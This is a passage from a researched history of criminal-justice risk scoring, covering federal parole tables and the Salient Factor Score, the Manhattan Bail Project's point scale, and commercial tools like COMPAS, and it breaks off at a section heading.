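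The participants' estimates of a prisoner's chance of success spanned 41 percentage points on average, as if one member had put it at 35% and another at 76%. Seeing a score did not increase their agreement, but it did change how long, on average, they would have held the prisoner. According to Gottfredson and colleagues, the participants considered even a reliable table only marginally useful, so the score may have influenced people who thought they had little need of it. Each group had about seven people, so one unusually strict member could move the average, and the cases were hypothetical.

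### A trial on real cases

The project also wanted a table that the federal board would use. It first offered one of California's base expectancy scores, which used seven facts about a prisoner. Researchers had built the score by multiple regression, which weights each fact by what it adds to the others. For example, a man of 27 could score 71 points if he had never used opiates, had no criminal relatives and was in prison for something other than burglary or bad checks, even if he had not gone five years without an arrest. In his range, 64% of men did well for two years after release. One alias and two earlier incarcerations would have lowered his score by 13 points and moved him into a range where 53% did well.

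The score had a correlation of 0.31 with the outcomes of federal parolees, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. It predicted about as well as it had in California, but the board rejected it. Members distrusted a measure based on only seven facts, though this objection was mostly mistaken, because regression drops facts that repeat what others already show. They also objected that nothing a prisoner did after admission could change the score, a reasonable point about policy that participants at the workshop had also made.

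The researchers then built a table closer to what the members wanted. It gave one point for each of 20 items, including a clean disciplinary record in prison, a plan to live with a wife or children, and a named parole adviser. They chose the items using 255 parolees and dropped those that did not work for another 60. The score correlated with outcomes at 0.53 in the larger sample and 0.44 in the smaller, but the smaller sample was not an independent test because the researchers had used it to select the items.

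*The Operational Use of an Experience Table*, by the National Council on Crime and Delinquency, describes the board's trial of the new table on actual cases between November 1971 and June 1972. The last digit of a prisoner's identification number determined whether members saw the table, wrote down their own estimate of his chances, did both or did neither. In the results below, "months held" means the delay the board imposed, with immediate parole counted as zero.

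| | Table and own estimate | Own estimate only | Table only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 575 | 477 | 173 | 956 |
| Average months held | 9.2 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 7.3 |
| Months held, best scores (17–20) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Months held, middle scores (8–16) | 9.6 | 8.2 | 8.3 | 7.5 |
| Months held, worst scores (1–7) | 11.4 | 12.3 | 12.9 | 8.8 |
| Strength of correlation between score and months held | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.18 |

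The length of the delay was more closely tied to the score when board members saw the table. But asking members for their own estimate of risk, without showing them a table, had nearly the same effect. Both procedures made the board think about risk and lengthened the average delay. The table shortened the delay only for prisoners with the best scores, by about half a month. The decision to grant parole did not depend significantly more on the score in any group.

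The longer delays are surprising, because the table predicted a higher success rate than the board did. It gave the average prisoner about a 70% chance of success, while members who had not seen it estimated 61% and those who had seen it still estimated only 60.5%. Members who saw the table moved closer to it in individual cases, but they were more willing to lower an estimate than to raise one.

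The trial's groups were not strictly random. Staff processed 272 cases without the required forms, partly because of Christmas holidays, and the researchers added these cases to the group that received neither procedure. They found no significant difference in scores or delays between the missed cases and the rest of that group. They also warned that members might have behaved differently because they knew they were being studied. The researchers had not yet followed the prisoners after release, so they could not tell whether the longer delays prevented any crime.

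The table brought members' estimates of risk closer together. When two members considered the same prisoner, their estimates differed by an average of 13 points if they had seen the table and 16 if they had not. Yet they split their votes in 21% of the cases with both the table and an estimate, compared with 16% of the cases with neither, a difference that could be due to chance. Much of their disagreement was evidently about something other than the prisoner's chances on parole.

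## The federal parole board's Salient Factor Score, 1972 to 1987

In October 1972, a few months after the trial of the experience table ended, the federal parole board began a pilot project in five northeastern prisons, which produced about a fifth of its cases. Examiners there scored each prisoner's risk and used a printed grid to find the customary time to serve. Parole officials at the 1971 workshop had seen little use in a risk table by itself, but the board adopted the new score to help it defend and control thousands of decisions.

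The Parole Decision-Making Project, the joint study behind both the trial and the grid, reported in 1973 that the board had been under heavy criticism for several years. In a speech that January, the board's chairman, Maurice Sigler, came close to agreeing with the critics. He said parole boards did not know whether they were using the right factors, and usually did not even know which factors they were using. A board could make one bank robber wait three years and a similar one five, and give both the same reasons. Writing those reasons down, as reformers wanted, would not by itself have removed the difference.

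The board also planned to hand routine cases to a larger staff of hearing examiners in five regions and keep policy and appeals for itself. Members who decided every case themselves could see a table as a threat to their authority, as many earlier boards had. But once examiners made the decisions, a table of expected terms increased the members' authority, because they could check the examiners' work against it.

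The board had taken part in the research from the start. According to *History of the Federal Parole System* (Hoffman, 2003), it requested the federal grant that paid for the study in 1969. In 1972 it set up its own research unit and hired Peter Hoffman, who had worked on the study, to run it. Hoffman later co-wrote many of the published tests of the score and wrote this official history, so much of the favorable evidence comes from someone with a stake in the result.

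### A grid built from past decisions

Board members first rated a sample of young offenders' cases over six months. The researchers could use these ratings of the seriousness of the offence and the prisoner's chances on parole to predict fairly accurately how long the board would make him wait for a review. The decision at the review depended mostly on his conduct in prison.

The researchers then suggested that the board rank offences by seriousness and decide for itself the term for each combination of offence and risk. The board did not feel ready to do this, and asked instead for a grid based on its decisions over the previous two years. The researchers calculated the median time served for each type of offence, grouped offences with similar medians into levels, and found the median for each combination of level and risk band. Two of the researchers smoothed the figures by eye. They widened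 each median into a range after informal talks with members and examiners. The pilot grid for adults gave these customary terms in months, including time already spent in jail.

| Offence level, with an example | Very good risk (9–11 points) | Good (6–8) | Fair (4–5) | Poor (0–3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (minor theft) | 6–10 | 8–12 | 10–14 | 12–16 |
| Low to moderate (forgery under $500) | 8–12 | 12–16 | 16–20 | 20–25 |
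| Moderate (planned theft) | 12–16 | 16–20 | 20–24 | 24–30 |
| High (selling heavy narcotics) | 16–20 | 20–26 | 26–32 | 32–38 |
| Very high (armed robbery) | 26–36 | 36–45 | 45–55 | 55–65 |
| Highest (willful homicide) | too few cases | too few cases | too few cases | too few cases |

The offence affected time served more than risk did. Among prisoners whose offences were rated moderate, the worst risks served about twice as long as the best, but among those rated "good" risks, armed robbers served about four times as long as petty thieves. This answered the old objection that a board going by risk alone would release killers before most other prisoners. The grid's terms were for prisoners who behaved well in prison. Examiners could hold a prisoner longer for misconduct or release him earlier for exceptional progress.

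Because the grid started from the board's own averages, members did not have to accept an outsider's view of how long a burglar should serve. The drawback was that the grid turned past practice into policy, whether or not that practice had been sound. *Classification for Parole Decision Policy* (Gottfredson, Cosgrove and colleagues, 1978) acknowledged that some people would see guidelines as merely codifying the status quo, but argued that an explicit policy is much easier for critics to challenge and for a board to revise.

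Leslie Wilkins, who co-directed the research, distinguished fairness, which required only that the board treat similar people alike, from justice, which also required the treatment itself to be right. He thought research could help only with fairness. He also thought that a board which balanced risk, seriousness and conduct, and ignored race, was unlikely to face accusations of racial bias. This was too hopeful, because the risk score counted convictions, which depend partly on where the police look for crime.

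### Nine items out of 66

The pilot's risk score had 11 items and came from a fairly small sample. A nine-item version, described in *Parole Decision-Making* (Hoffman and Beck, 1974), replaced it. This change helps explain why sources give different dates for the adoption of the Salient Factor Score. Hoffman's history dates the guidelines to the pilot of October 1972. *A Comparison of the Federal Sentencing Guidelines Criminal History Category* (Maxfield, Harer and colleagues, 2005) dates the board's adoption of the score as its main instrument to October 1973. Hoffman and Beck date nationwide use of the new version to 1 November 1973.

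The researchers drew three samples of people who left federal prisons in 1970, using digits of their prison numbers to approximate random selection. They built the score on 902 people released in the first half of the year, then tested it on another 919 from the same months and on 662 from the second half. They followed everyone for two years and counted a person as a failure if he received a new sentence of at least 60 days, went back to prison for breaking the rules of his release, or absconded.

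The samples included people who had left prison without parole, some of them at the end of their sentences. This improved on the Illinois tables, which covered only parolees, by showing what happened to prisoners whom the board had not chosen to release early. It did not show how those prisoners would have behaved if released sooner. People who left without supervision also could not fail by breaking supervision rules, so the measure was slightly biased in their favor.

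Hoffman and Beck compared 66 facts about each person with the outcome and set aside those with no statistically significant relation to it. They then dropped some of the facts that did predict the outcome. They left out earlier arrests that had not led to a conviction because using them to decide an individual's release posed ethical problems. They also left out a history of escape, which was too rare to be useful, and the longest job a person had held, which largely repeated what his recent employment showed. Hoffman and Beck said that these choices were matters of judgment as well as statistics.

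They added up the points for the remaining nine items, which was essentially Burgess's method. Seven items were worth one point each, while prior convictions and prior incarcerations were worth up to two each. A 1971 comparison by F. H. Simon had found that more complex methods fitted the original sample better but lost more predictive power on new people, so they were no more accurate in the end. Simple addition also gave examiners fewer chances to make scoring mistakes, which harm predictions as much as flaws in the scale do.

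The score's correlation with outcomes was 0.318 in the construction sample, 0.283 in the first validation sample and 0.270 in the second. Because the outcome could only be success or failure, even perfect prediction would have produced a correlation of about 0.75. A regression-based score from California had a correlation of 0.26 when tested on new people, so equal weights did not reduce accuracy here. The combined results for the two validation samples were as follows.

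| Band | Points | People | Favorable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very good | 9–11 | 227 | 91.2% |
| Good | 6–8 | 459 | 79.1% |
| Fair | 4–5 | 471 | 68.4% |
| Poor | 0–3 | 424 | 55.4% |
| All | 0–11 | 1,581 | 71% |

An AUC calculated from these bands is about 0.66, which is respectable but no better than that of many modern tools. The score also slightly overestimated the risk of failure in the poor and fair bands, where only 49.8% and 60.8% had succeeded in the construction sample.

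Most people succeeded even in the poor band, so the bands had no value by Ohlin and Duncan's index of predictive efficiency. But the grid used the difference between a 91% and a 55% chance of success to adjust the length of a term, which is a more sensible use of a weak predictor than forecasting whether each person would succeed or fail.

### Scoring one prisoner

Suppose a 30-year-old man is in federal prison for a planned theft. He has two earlier convictions, one at 22 that led to probation and one at 25 that led to six months in jail.

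| Item | His record | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Prior convictions (none 2, one or two 1, more 0) | Two | 1 |
| Prior incarcerations (none 2, one or two 1, more 0) | One | 1 |
| First commitment at 18 or older | Yes, at 25 | 1 |
| Present offence did not involve car theft | Yes | 1 |
| No revoked parole or new commitment while on parole | Yes | 1 |
| No dependence on heroin, cocaine or barbiturates | Yes | 1 |
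| Finished high school or an equivalent | No | 0 |
| Worked or studied full time for six of his last 24 months outside | Yes | 1 |
| Plans to live with a wife or children | No | 0 |
| Total | | 7 |

Seven points put him in the good band, where 79% of people in the validation samples succeeded. Planned theft was a moderate offence, so his customary term in the pilot grid was 16 to 20 months. If he had been out of work and dependent on heroin, he would have scored five points, with a range of 20 to 24 months. If he had finished school and had a wife to go home to, he would have scored nine, with a range of 12 to 16 months. An unmarried man who had left school early could therefore serve four months longer than a married man who had finished school and had the same criminal record.

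Before putting the score into use, the board made small changes to two definitions in the version the researchers had validated. The researchers had tested any past use of opiates or barbiturates, but the board counted only dependence and added cocaine. It also counted a new prison sentence received while on parole, even if nobody had formally revoked the parole.

### Overrides and consistency

Two examiners heard each case. To set a term outside the range, they had to explain why in writing and get another examiner's approval. If they thought the score was badly wrong about a prisoner's risk, they could substitute their own assessment, again with written reasons.

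Examiners might have stayed within the range just to avoid the trouble of departing from it. Gottfredson and Wilkins saw this danger, and suggested that colleagues or the board might also challenge an examiner who departed unusually rarely, who they thought might not be looking carefully enough.

The grid let examiners decide quickly. Hoffman summarizes a 1975 Justice Department evaluation in which observers found that the average hearing took 30 minutes, including 10 to 15 minutes to read the file. The examiners checked the score with the prisoner and then usually needed only two to five minutes to decide. They told him the tentative decision before he left, and he could appeal it at two levels.

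In the first four months of the pilot, 37% of the recommendations at initial hearings fell outside the grid. By 1978, according to Gottfredson and colleagues, examiners were departing from it in about 20% of cases. Some of that drop may have come from changes to the grid, because the board reviewed the departures every six months and could adjust the ranges.

The decline in departures is weaker evidence of consistency than it looks. A researcher would have to compare the time similar prisoners served before and after 1972 to find out whether their terms became more similar. The grid also left examiners to judge the seriousness of the offence, with a list of examples as a guide. An examiner who rated the man's theft as high instead of moderate would have moved his range from 16–20 months to 20–26 without departing from the guidelines. Terms probably became more consistent, since examiners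 who agreed on the ratings had a range of only a few months to choose from, but the departure figures don't measure by how much.

Congress put the arrangement into law with the Parole Commission and Reorganization Act of 1976. The act renamed the board the United States Parole Commission, required it to use explicit guidelines, and allowed departures only for good cause and with specific written reasons. It also gave prisoners the right to see most of their files before a hearing. The agency had grown from 48 posts in 1965 to 125 in 1974. A later chairman could revise the guidelines but would have needed Congress to get rid of them.

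State boards were also interested in the guidelines, though some were less interested in the score. Gottfredson and colleagues worked with seven boards, and four (North Carolina, Virginia, Louisiana and Missouri) put guidelines into use. These were mostly flowcharts that sorted prisoners by criminal record and conduct in prison. Where a state had no tested prediction tool and could not build one soon, the researchers left the risk score out. Many of the benefits board members hoped for, such as a defence against charges of arbitrariness, did not depend on prediction.

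### Retesting and revision

In 1974, Hoffman and Beck had called for regular retesting. The research unit first retested the score on 1,011 people released in 1972. The correlation between score and outcome was 0.32, slightly higher than in the first validation samples, and 74% of the group succeeded, up from 71%. The success rate in the good band was about 84%, calculated from the published results for each score. The figures had shifted slightly in the prisoners' favor, but far less than those in the 1938 Illinois table.

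A further test followed 1,260 people released in 1976 for one year and found that success rates in each band had stayed stable. Hoffman and Beck (1985), in *Recidivism Among Released Federal Prisoners*, then found that the score still predicted failure when they counted only new prison sentences of more than a year for crimes committed within five years of release. This was a useful check because the original measure had counted people who went back to prison only for breaking the rules of their release.

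The commission also changed the items. In 1977 it cut them from nine to seven and dropped schooling and plans to live with a family. The next revision, in use from August 1981, had six items and no longer counted employment. These changes made scoring more reliable and based it more on criminal record. They also ended the advantage that a married high-school graduate had over a man with the same record. The 1981 version still kept its accuracy in tests on people released in 1970–72, 1978 and 1987.

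The commission's own staff did most of this testing, but outsiders reached similar conclusions. Maxfield and colleagues cite a 1986 review for the National Academy of Sciences, which placed the score's accuracy at the high end of the range for parole studies and called it very stable across samples. They add that the commission retested and updated the score about every five years.

### The end of federal parole

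Congress ended parole for new federal crimes while the score was still passing its tests. The Sentencing Reform Act, part of the Comprehensive Crime Control Act of 1984, created the United States Sentencing Commission to write guidelines for judges. People who committed federal crimes on or after 1 November 1987 received fixed terms and could not get parole.

The Federal Judicial Center's *Sentencing Options Federal District Judges 1980* (1980) says that what would probably surprise a newly appointed judge most about sentencing was how power was then divided between the judge and the Parole Commission. Hoffman says that the decision to create sentencing guidelines rested in substantial part on the success of the parole guidelines. The claim is plausible, though Hoffman had an interest in making it. If examiners could set a release date from the offence and a few facts about the prisoner's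 past, a judge could use a similar grid at sentencing, and the prisoner would know how long he had to serve without waiting for a parole board.

The 1984 act was supposed to close the Parole Commission in 1992. But prisoners sentenced under the old law were still eligible for parole, and taking that away could have violated the constitutional ban on retroactive punishment. Congress extended the commission in 1990, 1996 and 2002, and in 1997 made it responsible for prisoners from the District of Columbia. The commission revised the score again in 1998, and federal regulations for District prisoners still included it in early 2026.

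The score also influenced sentencing. The new Sentencing Commission had too little time to build and test a prediction tool, so it adapted much of the Salient Factor Score for its criminal history category. A judge combines this category with the seriousness of the offence to find the sentencing range. A defendant gets three points for each earlier sentence of more than 13 months, two for each shorter sentence of at least 60 days, and one for each lesser sentence, with a limit of four points for lesser sentences. Committing the crime while under sentence, or within two years of leaving prison, adds more. The total places the defendant in one of six categories, and a higher total is worse, unlike in the Salient Factor Score. The man with seven Salient Factor points would have three criminal history points, one for probation and two for his six months in jail, which puts him in the second-lowest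 category.

The Sentencing Commission wanted the category to measure blame as well as risk, because it held that a repeat offender deserves more punishment than a first offender. It left out age on policy grounds. The two aims conflict over age, because young people reoffend more often, but few would say that a theft is more blameworthy at 20 than at 40.

Maxfield and colleagues estimated how much this choice had reduced accuracy. They took a sample of 6,062 US citizens sentenced in 1992 and analyzed the 85% who had been at liberty for at least two years. The 1998 version of the Salient Factor Score had an AUC of 0.731, compared with 0.699 for the criminal history category. When they compared only the four elements that the two tools shared, the gap fell from 0.032 to 0.012. When they added an experimental age component to the full criminal history category, the gap disappeared. The comparison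 came out in 2005, more than 17 years after the sentencing guidelines took effect.

With a further component for first offenders, the category reached 0.746 and outperformed the score. This figure may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers based the new component on the most predictive version they had tried in an earlier report on the same data. The component also counted arrests that had not led to a conviction, a kind of information that Hoffman and Beck had excluded in 1974. Maxfield and colleagues acknowledged that such arrests were highly predictive but that using them could raise legal and ethical problems.

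## Scoring defendants for release before trial, 1961 to 1987

Parole boards used risk tables to decide how much longer to hold convicted people. In 1961 a private foundation in New York began scoring newly arrested people to get them out of jail. At the time, defendants usually went free before trial only on money bail, which they forfeited if they missed court. Most could not raise the money themselves, so they paid a bondsman to guarantee it or, if they could not afford his fee, stayed in jail.

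The Vera Institute of Justice's *Status Report* (1991) traces the project to a 1960 conversation between Louis Schweitzer, a chemical engineer turned philanthropist, and a city corrections official. Schweitzer learned that the overcrowded jails held thousands of people on minor charges because they were too poor to pay bail. Judges could already release people on recognizance, meaning on a promise to return, but did so in fewer than 1% of cases. According to *A Short History of Vera's Work on the Judicial Process*, judges feared that most of the people they released would never come back.

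Schweitzer's staff first thought of a fund to pay poor people's bail, but that would have kept money as the test for release. They decided instead to give judges verified facts about a defendant's ties to the city. Schweitzer's new Vera Foundation (later the Vera Institute of Justice) began running the Manhattan Bail Project in October 1961.

### Five points to go home

Each morning, law students from New York University interviewed about 30 people in the cells before their first court appearance. *Bail in the United States* (Freed and Wald, 1964) describes how a student spent about ten minutes asking about the defendant's job, home and family, then checked the answers by telephone or with relatives in the courtroom, usually within an hour. The project excluded people charged with homicide or certain drug and sex offences.

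At first the interviewers relied on their own impressions, but they soon switched to a point scale. Herbert Sturz, the project's director, explained the scale in 1964 to the National Conference on Bail and Criminal Justice, a meeting of judges, police and lawyers called by Attorney General Robert Kennedy. Sturz used the example of a 35-year-old man he called Walter Layne.

| Fact about the defendant | Points |
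|---|---|
| Stable residence: six months at his present address, a year at the one before | +2 |
| Family ties: lives with his wife and child | +2 |
| Good ratings in his present job (three months) and his last one (three years) | +2 |
| Three misdemeanor convictions | −1 |
| Total | 5 |

A defendant needed at least five points for a recommendation. Layne was charged with felonious assault and carrying a concealed weapon. The charges did not lower his score, although the staff could consider them when they reviewed his case. His job helped him qualify for release, but his employer said he would have to hire someone else if Layne was not back at work the next day.

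Vera's staff must have set the weights by judgment because, unlike Burgess, they had almost no failures to count. In the project's first year, judges released about five of its defendants a week, or about 260 in all. At the failure rate Sturz later reported, two or three of them would have disappeared. No statistical method could have shown from so few cases whether a steady job mattered more than a family.

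### The withheld recommendations

During that first year, Vera tested its influence on judges by withholding its recommendation for a control group, half of the defendants it considered good risks. Sturz reported that judges released 60% of the defendants Vera recommended and 14% of the control group, while Freed and Wald give 59% and 16%. In both accounts, a recommendation backed by verified facts roughly quadrupled the chance of release.

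The experiment showed that judges would act on a recommendation, but it could not show that the points predicted anything, because Vera already considered everyone in both groups a good risk. By the time of the conference, judges had released 2,630 people on Vera's recommendation, and 24, about 1%, had failed to return. Another 1.5% had missed a court date but came back on their own or after Vera's staff found them. Most people with low scores had no chance to show whether they would also have returned.

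Vera also sent every released defendant a letter, in his own language, with the time and place of his next appearance. It telephoned those who could not read and often enlisted an employer or relative to get a defendant to court. These efforts may explain the low failure rate just as well as the selection does. Over the same period, the share of interviewed people whom Vera recommended for release rose from 28% to 65%. Most of the releases came after the first year, as the standard loosened, so the original standard had probably kept many reliable people in jail.

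Vera also compared the two groups' outcomes in court. Freed and Wald report that 60% of the recommended defendants whom judges released were acquitted or had their cases dismissed, against 23% of the control group. Among those convicted, one in six of the released group went to prison, against 96% of the control group. Waiting in jail probably hurt a defendant's case, but these figures exaggerate the harm, because the first group included only people whom judges had chosen to release, and judges may have chosen those with the weakest cases against them.

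### Copies without local tests

New York City took over the service in 1964 and had the probation office run it in all five boroughs. By spring 1964, Washington, Des Moines, St. Louis and Chicago had their own projects. In Des Moines, judges accepted 178 of the first 180 recommendations. Sturz wanted researchers to compare these projects, and he warned the conference that the answers for New York would not necessarily apply to Kalamazoo, Austin or Omaha.

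Congress then wrote the idea into law with the Bail Reform Act of 1966, which required federal judges to consider a defendant's family and community ties. These were the facts that interviewers at the Vera Institute of Justice collected. The act was the first reform of the federal bail system since 1789, according to the institute's *50 Years of Innovation*. In a report of about 1973, the institute said that more than 100 jurisdictions had adapted its approach.

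The *Overview of Pretrial Risk Assessment Validation Study Findings* says that many places simply took over Vera's criteria and weights. This was understandable at first, because the scale was cheap to use, the 1% failure rate was persuasive, and a new programme had no outcomes of its own from which to build a better one. Lack of data stopped being an excuse after a year or two, once the programme had released enough people to check the scale against its own records.

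Researchers checked in some places, and the results were discouraging. The *Overview* reports Chris Eskridge's 1981 tally of studies from the 1960s and 1970s.

| Fact about the defendant | Studies in which it predicted court appearance | Studies in which it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Community ties | 4 | 10 |
| Employment | 4 | 1 |
| Telephone | 2 | 2 |
| Prior record | 5 | 4 |

Community ties, the main idea behind the scale, did worst. The tally is slightly biased against them, because a small study can easily miss a real difference, and judges who trusted the scale would have released few people with weak ties. But *Pretrial Release*, a study of Washington, also found that missed court dates seemed unrelated to residence in the community, though they were related to unemployment and drug use.

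### Testing the New York scale

In 1970, the Vera Institute of Justice's *Bail and parole jumping* reported on Manhattan defendants from early 1967, when the probation office was making the recommendations. Of the released defendants whom the office had recommended, 9.4% failed to appear, compared with 19.3% of those it had investigated but not recommended. The recommendations separated better risks from worse ones, but 9.4% is far above the 1% that had made the project famous, even allowing for differences in how the two counts defined a failure.

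In 1974, 13 years after the project began, the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld tested the scale's separate items in *An Evaluation of the Pretrial Services Agency*. He examined the point system of the Brooklyn programme, which Vera had taken back from the probation office in 1973, and found that it generally worked but was too complicated. For example, 77% of defendants got the top score for residence, so dividing the remaining 23% into three further grades was of little use.

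Lazarsfeld's team replaced the grades with six yes-or-no items worth one point each. Four covered family ties, length of residence, work or school, and whether the staff had verified at least two of the defendant's answers. The two new items were whether he had a telephone and whether he expected a friend or relative at his first hearing. The team then scored 4,715 people whom Brooklyn judges had released on recognizance in the autumn of 1973.

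| Points | People | Missed court at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 113 | 34.5% |
| 1 | 310 | 32.9% |
| 2 | 623 | 26.8% |
| 3 | 879 | 15.9% |
| 4 | 1,116 | 13.7% |
| 5 | 1,067 | 12.0% |
| 6 | 607 | 7.7% |

These figures give an AUC of about 0.64, close to that of the federal parole score of the same years. Risk drops most between two points and three, which would have been the natural place for a cut-off. Lazarsfeld nevertheless suggested recommending people with two points, if one of these was for verified answers, so that as many people as possible would qualify, since the aim was still to get people out of jail.

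The new scale would have given a full recommendation to 60% of defendants instead of 52%, and the share of those defendants who missed court would have risen only from 12% to 13%. But Lazarsfeld calculated these figures from cases in the same period that his team had used to design the scale, and he said the agency would need to study the scale carefully once it was in use.

Brooklyn's scale then spread to the rest of New York City. The New York City Criminal Justice Agency, which took over the work in 1977, acknowledges that the 1974 validation used only Brooklyn data and covered only the lower criminal court. In the agency's later records, recommended defendants across the city missed court less often than others. But the agency was still scoring only community ties when *Prediction of Pretrial Failure to Appear* (Siddiqi, 2002) tested a replacement that also counted earlier missed court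 dates and open cases.

### From flight to danger

Vera's scale was meant to predict only whether a defendant would return to court, because officially that was all a judge could consider. Wade McCree, a federal judge in Michigan, told the 1964 conference it was well established that preventing crime before trial was not a proper ground for refusing bail. He admitted that in practice, public anger after a shocking crime often kept a defendant in jail for weeks or months even though he was likely to appear for trial. Sturz also addressed worries about crime, saying that as far as Vera knew, the police had rearrested only 12 of its 2,630 released defendants on new charges.

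In the 1970s, states began changing their bail laws to let judges openly consider danger to the community. Congress followed with the Bail Reform Act of 1984, which allowed a federal court to hold a defendant before trial if the government proved, by clear and convincing evidence at a hearing, that no conditions of release would reasonably assure other people's safety.

Prosecutors used the act against Anthony Salerno and Vincent Cafaro, and an appeals court struck down the provision as a violation of due process. The Supreme Court upheld it in *United States v. Salerno* (1987). The defendants had argued that the only proper concern in setting bail was preventing flight. As Annenberg Classroom's *'Preventive Detention' Is Found Constitutional* explains, the Court held that protecting the public could also justify setting a higher bail or denying it. Stevenson and Cox note that people awaiting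 trial now make up about a fifth of all people incarcerated in the United States, and that the law justifies holding them largely as prevention.

In Brooklyn in 1974, if a defendant had too few points, the staff left the space for the recommendation stamp blank, and he was no worse off than before Vera existed. Once the law allowed detention for dangerousness, a bad score could be used to argue for jailing a defendant.

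It also left many courts with a scale designed to predict missed court dates rather than new offences. Hennepin County, Minnesota, which includes Minneapolis, had used a "modified Vera scale" since 1972, with New York's minimum of five points. Goodman (1992) reports in *Pretrial Release Study* that county officials asked for a review after 18 years because they doubted that the scale could predict new offences. Two local studies in the 1980s had already suggested that many of its items did not even predict missed dates. Officials also wanted to know whether items such as years spent in the area favoured white defendants. Meanwhile, the jail was so full that every Friday the chief judge had to release people whom other judges had detained that week.

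According to the *Overview*, Goodman found that people who had lived in the area for at least five years were more likely to appear in court, but length of residence was not among the predictors of rearrest. Youth and earlier convictions predicted rearrest but not missed court dates. Defendants facing drug charges were more likely than others both to come to court and to be arrested again, so a drug charge should improve a defendant's score for appearance and worsen the score for rearrest. About a quarter of the defendants had stayed in jail until their cases ended, and Goodman acknowledged that leaving them out biased the estimates.

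Hennepin's results could not safely be applied to neighbouring Ramsey County either. A 1994 study there found, contrary to the Hennepin results, that people facing drug charges were less likely to be rearrested. Chance or differences in method may explain the contradiction, but a county that borrowed its neighbour's weights could not have known whether they suited its own defendants.

Many later tools combined both outcomes in a single score. Virginia's pretrial tool of 2003, usually described as the first statewide one built from data, predicted "pretrial misconduct", which could mean either a missed court date or a new arrest. Connecticut also had a combined scale, and its sentencing commission asked the Urban Institute (2019) whether two separate tools would be better. A judge can't tell from a combined score which outcome is more likely. This matters because a letter or telephone call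 may be enough for someone likely to forget a court date but will not stop someone likely to commit a robbery.

New York kept to the original purpose of ensuring that defendants return to court. The Vera Institute of Justice's *A Means to an End* explains that state law allows bail only for this purpose. The New York City Criminal Justice Agency (2026) still gives judges a score only for the likelihood of return, with an estimate of the defendant's chance of attending every required hearing if released without bail.

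## COMPAS and the companies that sell risk tools

Burgess, the Vera Institute and the federal parole board all published their scoring rules, so any agency could copy them for free. From the 1990s on, many agencies bought a tool from a company instead. *Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* (Brenner et al., 2020) found that some states had built their own parole tools, others used simple scores with public formulas, and others bought commercial products. The best-known commercial tools are the Level of Service Inventory and COMPAS.

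The Canadian psychologists Don Andrews and James Bonta designed the Level of Service Inventory, and the Toronto test publisher Multi-Health Systems released the revised version (LSI-R) in 1995. An interviewer scores 54 items about the person's criminal record, work, money, family, housing, friends, drinking, drug use and attitudes. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the LSI-R is one of the most widely used tools in the world for sentencing and probation. Its designers chose how to combine the items based on theory and earlier research, rather than using machine learning to find the best formula from data.

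COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Its maker, Northpointe, now trades as equivant. Staff enter up to 137 facts from a person's file and an interview, and the software produces separate scores from one to ten for the risk of failure before trial, of any new offence and of a violent one. Each score is a rank within a comparison group. A ten means the person's raw score falls in the top tenth of that group, and a judge cannot tell from the score alone how many such people reoffend.

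Both products also assess needs, meaning problems that staff might be able to address, such as drug use or unemployment. The old parole tables gave a board one figure for one decision. A probation officer uses a needs assessment to plan treatment and repeats it later to see whether the person has changed, which gave companies much more to sell than a table.

### What an agency buys

The Wisconsin Department of Corrections, which runs the state's prisons and probation, bought COMPAS as a package. The *Addendum* to its contract gave an unlimited number of staff access to versions for prisoners, people leaving prison, women and young people, along with software for planning and managing cases. It also set the fees for the first three years.

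| Year to June | Training and other services | Software | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | $423,500 | $182,500 | $606,000 |
| 2012 | $305,000 | $445,000 | $750,000 |
| 2013 | $251,100 | $615,000 | $866,100 |

In the first year, services cost more than twice as much as software. From January 2011 to June 2013, the schedule included 111 three-day training sessions at $4,900 each. A rival company could undercut Northpointe's licence fee, but the state would have to retrain its staff if it switched.

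COMPAS also became part of the Wisconsin Department of Corrections' daily work. The department's *Becky Young Recidivism Reduction Annual Report* (2025) puts spending on the software package at $1,156,321 for the year to June 2025, when staff completed 29,181 assessments and wrote 23,887 new case plans. That is at most about $40 per assessment. Staff also use the software to prepare sentencing reports, assign work and track drug tests. The risk level helps determine how closely an officer supervises someone, which programmes that person can enter and what happens if they break the rules. To replace COMPAS, the department would have to move its records and rewrite many of these procedures.

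Other customers bought similar bundles. In 2016 Northpointe launched a version that tracked treatment, tests and court appearances for drug courts and other specialty courts (Northpointe, 2016). California Courts agreed to a discounted price of $1,500 per user for Northpointe's pretrial and case management software.

Bids to supply El Paso County, Texas, with assessment software for 60 users give a rough idea of what it costs to change supplier. El Paso County's *Automated Screening, Assessing, and Case Management System (re-do)* (2014) lists starting prices of $13,000 from the existing supplier and $38,000 and $39,880 from its two rivals. The existing supplier's price was lower partly because the county was already paying for its software. The annual renewal prices were closer, at $18,500 for the existing supplier and $22,680 and $32,000 for the others. Northpointe was one of the three bidders,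 so it did face competition.

The company that sells COMPAS seems to have faced less competition in New York, whose prison system began using the tool in 1998 after a competitive tender. Martha Rayner, a law professor at Fordham University, said the company had not faced a competitive bid in the state since the 1990s. Under the contract, the company owns any improvements made specially for New York, so the state cannot take them to another supplier. In 2022 Rayner asked the state for the formula its parole board used, the cut-offs between risk levels, the comparison group and any validation studies. The state refused, and she sued.

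### The argument for secrecy

In *Matter of Rayner v New York State Dept. of Corr* (2023), the Supreme Court, Albany County, which is a trial court, ruled against Rayner. Eugenie Jackson, the statistician who leads equivant's research on these tools, had testified that employees spent countless hours developing the New York version. The judge reasoned that the secret formula had commercial value because another contractor could use it to supply the same scores at a much lower cost if the state published it. This reasoning also suggests that secrecy raises the price New York pays.

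*The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) criticizes the company but acknowledges that COMPAS came out of years of research, and that a company needs some protection to invest in such work. It argues that courts no longer need that investment. Several studies have found that simple models using age and past crimes predict just as well, and academics will build them for free.

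This reply is strong on the formula itself, but academics rarely train thousands of probation officers or run a help desk. A company could still charge for that work if its formula were public. Courts are willing to adopt a tool with a published formula, since many use the Public Safety Assessment, which a foundation provides for free.

### Who tests the tools

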